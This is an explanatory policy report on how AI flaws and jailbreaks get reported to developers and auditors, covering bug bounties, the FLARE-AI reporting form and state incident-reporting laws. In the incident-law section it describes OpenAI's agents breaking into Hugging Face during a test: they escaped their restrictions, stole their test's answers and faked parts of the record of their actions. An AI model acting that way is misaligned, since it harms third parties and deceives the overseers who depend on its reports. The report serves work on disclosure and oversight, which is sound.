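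A researcher who opens a second account after a ban therefore probably doesn't violate section 1201, but may still breach the company's terms or the computer-fraud law. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Copyright Office thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, a problem that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address. The Office is now considering ten groups of proposed exemptions that would take effect in October 2027 and is accepting comments until March, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

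### One report for several developers

A flaw that a researcher finds in one chatbot may also exist in others. Some of Zou and colleagues' attack strings, for example, worked on products from three companies. If the researcher tells only one developer, the other developers' products may remain vulnerable.

Under coordinated disclosure in software security, the finder of a flaw privately tells everyone who can fix it, often through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, and publishes after they have had time to act. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers coordinate in this way or share reports with competitors. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

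They therefore built a common form, also called FLARE-AI, with advice from 49 experts. It works as follows:

1. The finder answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third leads to guidance on contacting the right authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
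2. The form asks for details that suit the case. Only six fields are compulsory, but a finder can fill in up to 30. Developers particularly want to know the model's version and how the finder reached it, for instance through a website or another company's app.
3. The software produces a report that other programs can read. The finder can download it or send it to several developers, security agencies, flaw databases and coordinators at once.

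Following an earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the form covers problems such as biased or otherwise harmful answers as well as security holes. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the designers fixed several sources of confusion. The designers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Longpre and colleagues do not list private auditors among the types of recipient, but adding them could be simple. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes coordination centres where organisations subscribe to the labels that concern them, so that Meta, for example, receives every report labelled "Llama 3.3". An auditor could subscribe to the label of every model it had certified.

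### From a finder to a revised certificate

Suppose an auditor certifies in March that a hospital's chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. In June, a pharmacist discovers that it recommends one when she formats her question in an unusual way. Her discovery has to pass through several people before the certificate can be changed.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong today |
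|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The pharmacist repeats the test and records the results | She stops because she fears losing her account |
| Report | She tells the hospital's supplier and the model's developer | She finds no reporting channel, or the rules exclude jailbreaks |
| Repair | The developer reproduces the flaw and changes a filter | The report omits the version, or the developer considers the flaw unimportant |
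| Warn others | Other developers check their own models | Nobody tells them |
| Inform the auditor | The developer or a coordinator forwards the report | Nobody has a duty to do so |
| Retest | The auditor tries the attack on the repaired product | The auditor's access ended in March |
| Revise | The auditor amends the certificate and alerts the hospital | The hospital continues to rely on the old one |

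An outsider who finds a flaw often has no clear way to report it to the company. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. These policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times, and only three of those mentions made them eligible. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

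Those may be good reasons not to pay for a report. But the hospital's auditor would still want to know about a jailbreak that affects only one patient's session, because that patient could take the wrong dose.

The third step depends on the developer's judgement. SecurityWeek reported a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic rejected the claim. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own product. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes an independent panel for such disputes.

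A contract could fix the later steps. The auditor could make the certificate conditional on the developer forwarding every confirmed flaw within the certificate's scope and allowing the auditor to retest after each repair. A developer that refused would be asking the hospital to rely on a certificate that nobody had promised to keep accurate.

### Rewards for jailbreaks

Some companies pay outsiders for reports through bug bounties. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous biology questions without triggering moderation. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the July announcement, OpenAI did not say whether anyone had won the original prize.

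The reward is large compared with the cost of a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI estimates at $14,000 or more. But researchers who fail may get nothing for their work. An unclaimed reward is as hard to interpret as a clean audit unless the company reveals how many people tried.

After the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities. Methods of revealing Claude's hidden instructions don't count, since Anthropic publishes those instructions. Anthropic used an earlier bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, to test filters before deploying them.

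In both companies' programmes, reports go to the developer, so an auditor hears about them only if the developer passes them on. A finder bound by OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement may not be free to help. Government testers have better prospects, at least with Anthropic, which promised designated government partners more early access to its future models, according to Quartz (2026). A private auditor could still ask for the number of valid reports, their severity and how long each repair took.

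Bounties are also limited by their narrow scope. A contest about biological weapons or hacking would pay nothing for the pharmacist's discovery, even though that discovery might matter more to the hospital than anything found in the contests.

### Threat reports and legal duties

Developers also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have detected. These reach auditors and the public at the same time. Anthropic's account of a rival extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, for example, gives auditors reason to test for that weakness. But they would need the wording that worked to repeat the attack, and a developer has good reason not to publish it. The developer also chooses which cases to include, and can't describe misuse it failed to notice.

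Laws could make disclosure depend less on the developer's choice. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to report "critical safety incidents", and all three laws define the term identically. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the definition may not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

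Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the break-in caused no known injuries. The fourth requires an incident to meet three conditions.

| Condition | Reason to think the break-in met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents escaped their restrictions and stole the answers to their test | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
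| This happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking skills, and did not intend an attack on a real company | The agents were taking part in a test of hacking |
| The incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The agents attacked a real company without instructions to do so | The financial damage was limited |

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before investigators found that some agents had faked parts of the record of their actions. That finding strengthens the case for the first condition, though the third is still the hardest to meet.

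OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The three state laws might not have required it to do so. Even a compulsory report has to include little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena also worry that reports will sit in state agencies with limited authority, and nothing in their account suggests that private auditors would receive copies.

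The gap is even wider for jailbreaks. If someone posted a universal jailbreak of a popular chatbot, the developer would apparently have no duty to report it under these definitions until it contributed to serious harm. Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover unexpected events and failures of safeguards before anyone gets hurt. That would help auditors only if the agencies could share what they learned.

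### The risk of helping copycats

A detailed report of a jailbreak is also a set of instructions for using it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of such reports would attract thieves. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects the same concern. It gives a public technique the highest score for discoverability and gives a zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

The usual approach is to delay publication until the developer has had time to act, customarily 90 days. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure led companies to release software patches much faster. The 90-day deadline suits AI less well, because some versions of an attack may still work when it arrives.

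Restricting the details can help where delay is not enough. The affected developers and the auditor could receive the pharmacist's exact wording, while the hospital learned only that the certificate was suspended until a retest. The hospital could then stop patients using the chatbot for questions about doses, and a copycat would learn very little. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of theft by not storing reports centrally, although someone could still steal a copy from a recipient.

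Secrecy is less useful when others are likely to find the same flaw. For example, other people noticed ChatGPT's strange response to repetition independently of Nasr and colleagues. Withholding a flaw like that from auditors would not reliably keep attackers from learning of it.

The people with the most valuable methods may never report them. A criminal who makes money from a jailbreak loses that income once the developer fixes it, and OpenAI asks bounty applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. Even an auditor who received every report would learn mainly what honest finders know. The developer's misuse logs may contain traces of the other methods, since attackers have to send requests to the live product to use them, but auditors rarely see those logs.
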